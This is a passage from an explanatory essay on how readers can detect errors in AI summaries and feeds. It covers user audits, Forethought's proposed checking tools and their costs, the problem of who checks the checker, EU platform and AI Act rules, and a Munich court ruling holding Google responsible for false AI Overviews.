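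After a year, though, she would still know the error rate only roughly. If the true rate was 10%, her estimate could easily be off by seven percentage points, and the company would probably have changed the model in the meantime. If 1,000 users each spent six minutes a month on one audit and shared the results, they would get a monthly estimate accurate to within about two points. That estimate might not apply to what she reads, since the tool could do worse on medicine than on sport, but with enough audits the users could calculate a separate rate for each topic.

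The random choice shouldn't be left to the summariser's maker, which gains if the audit finds few errors. A browser or an outside organisation could make it instead. Users will also miss some errors, so planting a few would show how thoroughly they check.

### Software that checks other text

Software can do some of this checking. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several such tools and estimates their costs at December 2025 prices.

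| Tool | What the reader would see | Estimated cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context notes | A short correction or caveat beside a misleading post | $0.01 to $0.10 per tweet-length post | Deployed on X; proposed for the whole web |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Marks on loaded wording, selective quotation and misused citations | At least $1, perhaps hundreds, per hour of reading | Early versions of the assessment exist |
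| Reliability tracking | A public figure's record of true claims, correct predictions and kept promises | Cents to hundreds of dollars per person assessed | Early prototypes |
| Provenance tracing | The chain of sources behind a claim | No figure | Proposed |

The estimate for rhetoric highlighting assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour with 20 sentences each, and that the software queries a language model five times per sentence at 1,000 tokens a time. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit companies charge by.)

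30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens

Forethought concludes that marking up everything a person reads would be too expensive for most people, but the cost of marking up a text is the same however many people read it. Even if a three-page article cost $10 to mark up, the cost per reader would be a hundredth of a cent if 100,000 people read it. Popular articles would therefore be marked up first, while a letter from a landlord or a little-read medical page might not be marked up at all.

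X already uses context notes, which users write on misleading posts. X shows a note with the post if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. Software now writes some of the notes, under the same approval process. Context notes are one of the few designs that can correct an omission, because a note can supply a fact that the post left out. However, readers' agreement doesn't make a note true, and a correct note on a subject that divides the parties may never win enough support to appear.

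Forethought expects the larger difficulty to be social, since most people won't look for such tools themselves. It suggests building them into browsers and platforms, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone else. In a 2026 article, Forethought describes how the same tools could do harm. Good reasoning is hard to define, so people may trust a checking tool too much or too little. They may also keep using a flawed early tool after better ones exist because they trust it more. Some tools might not be designed to find the truth at all, and users might not be able to tell.

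In Forethought's forecasts, some people also end up in closed bubbles because nearly everything they learn passes through their own AI systems, and powerful groups sabotage checking tools or spread doubt about them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that anyone who devotes enough computing power to such tools will be able to build strong versions quickly, which would include people who want to deceive.

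### Who checks the checker

Each of these tools is itself a filter. Rhetoric highlighting selects which sentences to mark, and it can miss some or mark the wrong ones. If users can't trust a summary without checking it, they apparently can't trust the checker without a second checker, and so on without end.

As an argument that checkers are useless, this fails, because a checker doesn't have to be perfect to leave fewer errors behind. Suppose each checker misses 20% of the errors it is capable of finding, but a share *s* of all errors is invisible to every checker. The share that gets past *n* checkers is then

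*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2^*n*

If *s* is zero, one checker misses 20% of errors, two miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. If *s* is 10%, the figures are 28%, 13.6% and 10.7%, and adding more checkers can't bring the total below 10%. The regress is therefore serious only when checkers share blind spots.

The first reply to the regress is to use an independent checker. A checker built on the same model as the summariser, or trained on similar text, will probably share many of its errors, even if it has a different brand name. A database of company addresses, a calculator or a person who was at the meeting is much less likely to share them. Long chains of AI checks can also add errors, and Forethought warns that these can accumulate when models repeatedly process one another's output. If a claim passes through five steps that are each independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only about 77%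 of the time.

Another response is to publish the filter's method. Forethought considers a method that outsiders can audit "probably essential" for reliability tracking. Critics can find flaws in a published method, and users who disagree with its choice of sources can change it. But few users will read it, and even an exact description of how a checker works may not show how often it is wrong. Politicians and advertisers could also study the method to learn how to avoid being flagged.

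An outside audit can measure how often a filter errs. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests an independent organisation that would evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are. Users would then have to trust the auditor, which moves the problem of trust back a step. But one auditor can serve millions of users and check a sample far more thoroughly than any of them could. Rival companies and journalists also have reason to expose the auditor's mistakes. People trust restaurant hygiene ratings for similar reasons.

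The chain of checkers ends when someone compares a sample with the unfiltered source. A checker can also make this comparison easy for its user. If it marks a quotation as misleading and shows the full original paragraph beside it, she can judge the quotation in a few seconds without having to trust the checker. She still depends on the checker for the quotations it didn't mark.

### What European law requires

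In European Union law, the articles most directly relevant to whether users can notice and correct a filter's errors are two in the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and two in the AI Act.

| Article | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, 27 | Platforms explain the main criteria of their ranking and make any choice between rankings easy to reach | In full effect since 17 February 2024 |
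| Digital Services Act, 38 | Very large platforms and search engines offer at least one ranking without profiling | In full effect since 17 February 2024 |
| AI Act, 50 | Companies disclose chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text, and mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| AI Act, 14 | People can oversee and override high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

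The law firm Freshfields explains that Article 27's duty to describe a ranking in the terms and conditions doesn't cover search engines, and that platforms needn't reveal how much weight each criterion has. A user may learn that her feed depends on "watch history" without learning whether it counts for 5% or 90% of the ranking.

Article 38 gives people the option of a feed that doesn't draw on their personal data, but this feed is still filtered and could leave out just as much, for example by ranking posts by popularity. A user who can find it could compare it with the personalised feed to see what profiling adds and removes. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes the option counter-intuitive and difficult to reach.

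A Dutch case has tested what "easily accessible" means. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to find and to remember each Dutch user's choice. Fabbri reports that the court thought choosing again at every visit would lead to "choice fatigue".

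Meta changed its apps for most Dutch users in January 2026, and an appeal court upheld the order in March. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. If Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version used in the rest of the EU. Comparing Dutch users with users in neighbouring countries could show how much more often people use a control that stays where they set it.

Article 14 of the AI Act is the only one of the four that mentions automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The article covers tools such as software that ranks job applicants, but generally not news feeds or search summaries. The experiments on general warnings suggest that awareness does little by itself. For some uses of biometric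 identification, the article also requires two people to confirm each match separately, which helps most if each decides before learning the other's view.

The EU postponed these high-risk rules in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas the Act lists, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

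Article 50 is mostly about labels. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, it covers how chatbots identify themselves, how companies mark AI-generated content, and how they label deepfakes and certain published texts. For instance, the law firm CMS says an AI-written summary of a corporate report on a company's investor page needs a label unless a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. None of the four articles obliges a search company to tell users how often its summaries are wrong.

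### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has held Google responsible for particular errors in its AI Overviews. In January 2026, when people typed a publishing company's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted the suggestion, they saw an AI Overview that described the company as known for dubious practices and linked it to firms with which it had no connection. PPC Land reports that the first source cited in both disputed Overviews was an article that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a similar text was still appearing eight days later.

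In May, the regional court LG München I (2026) barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts had treated search engines as intermediaries, responsible for other people's pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made.

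Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that users' ability to check doesn't remove responsibility for a false statement. An Overview reads as a complete answer, so users generally have no reason to check it, and the feature would be much less useful if they had to check every link. This is close to premise 3 of the argument for pessimism, that filters make comparison rarer. The court also found that Google could compare an Overview with its sources itself, which would move some of the work of checking from readers to the company.

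The ruling is a preliminary injunction and may not stand. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Days after the ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and it declined to treat the summaries as the search company's own commercial communication.

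If other courts follow the Munich court, companies will hear about errors from people who are unusually good at finding them. A publisher falsely accused of running a scam knows at once that the claim is wrong, even though nothing alerts an ordinary reader to the error. But this helps only with false statements that harm someone who can recognise the error and afford to complain. When an Overview about back pain leaves out a review that found no benefit from a treatment, no company's reputation suffers, and the patients who might have complained don't know the review exists.
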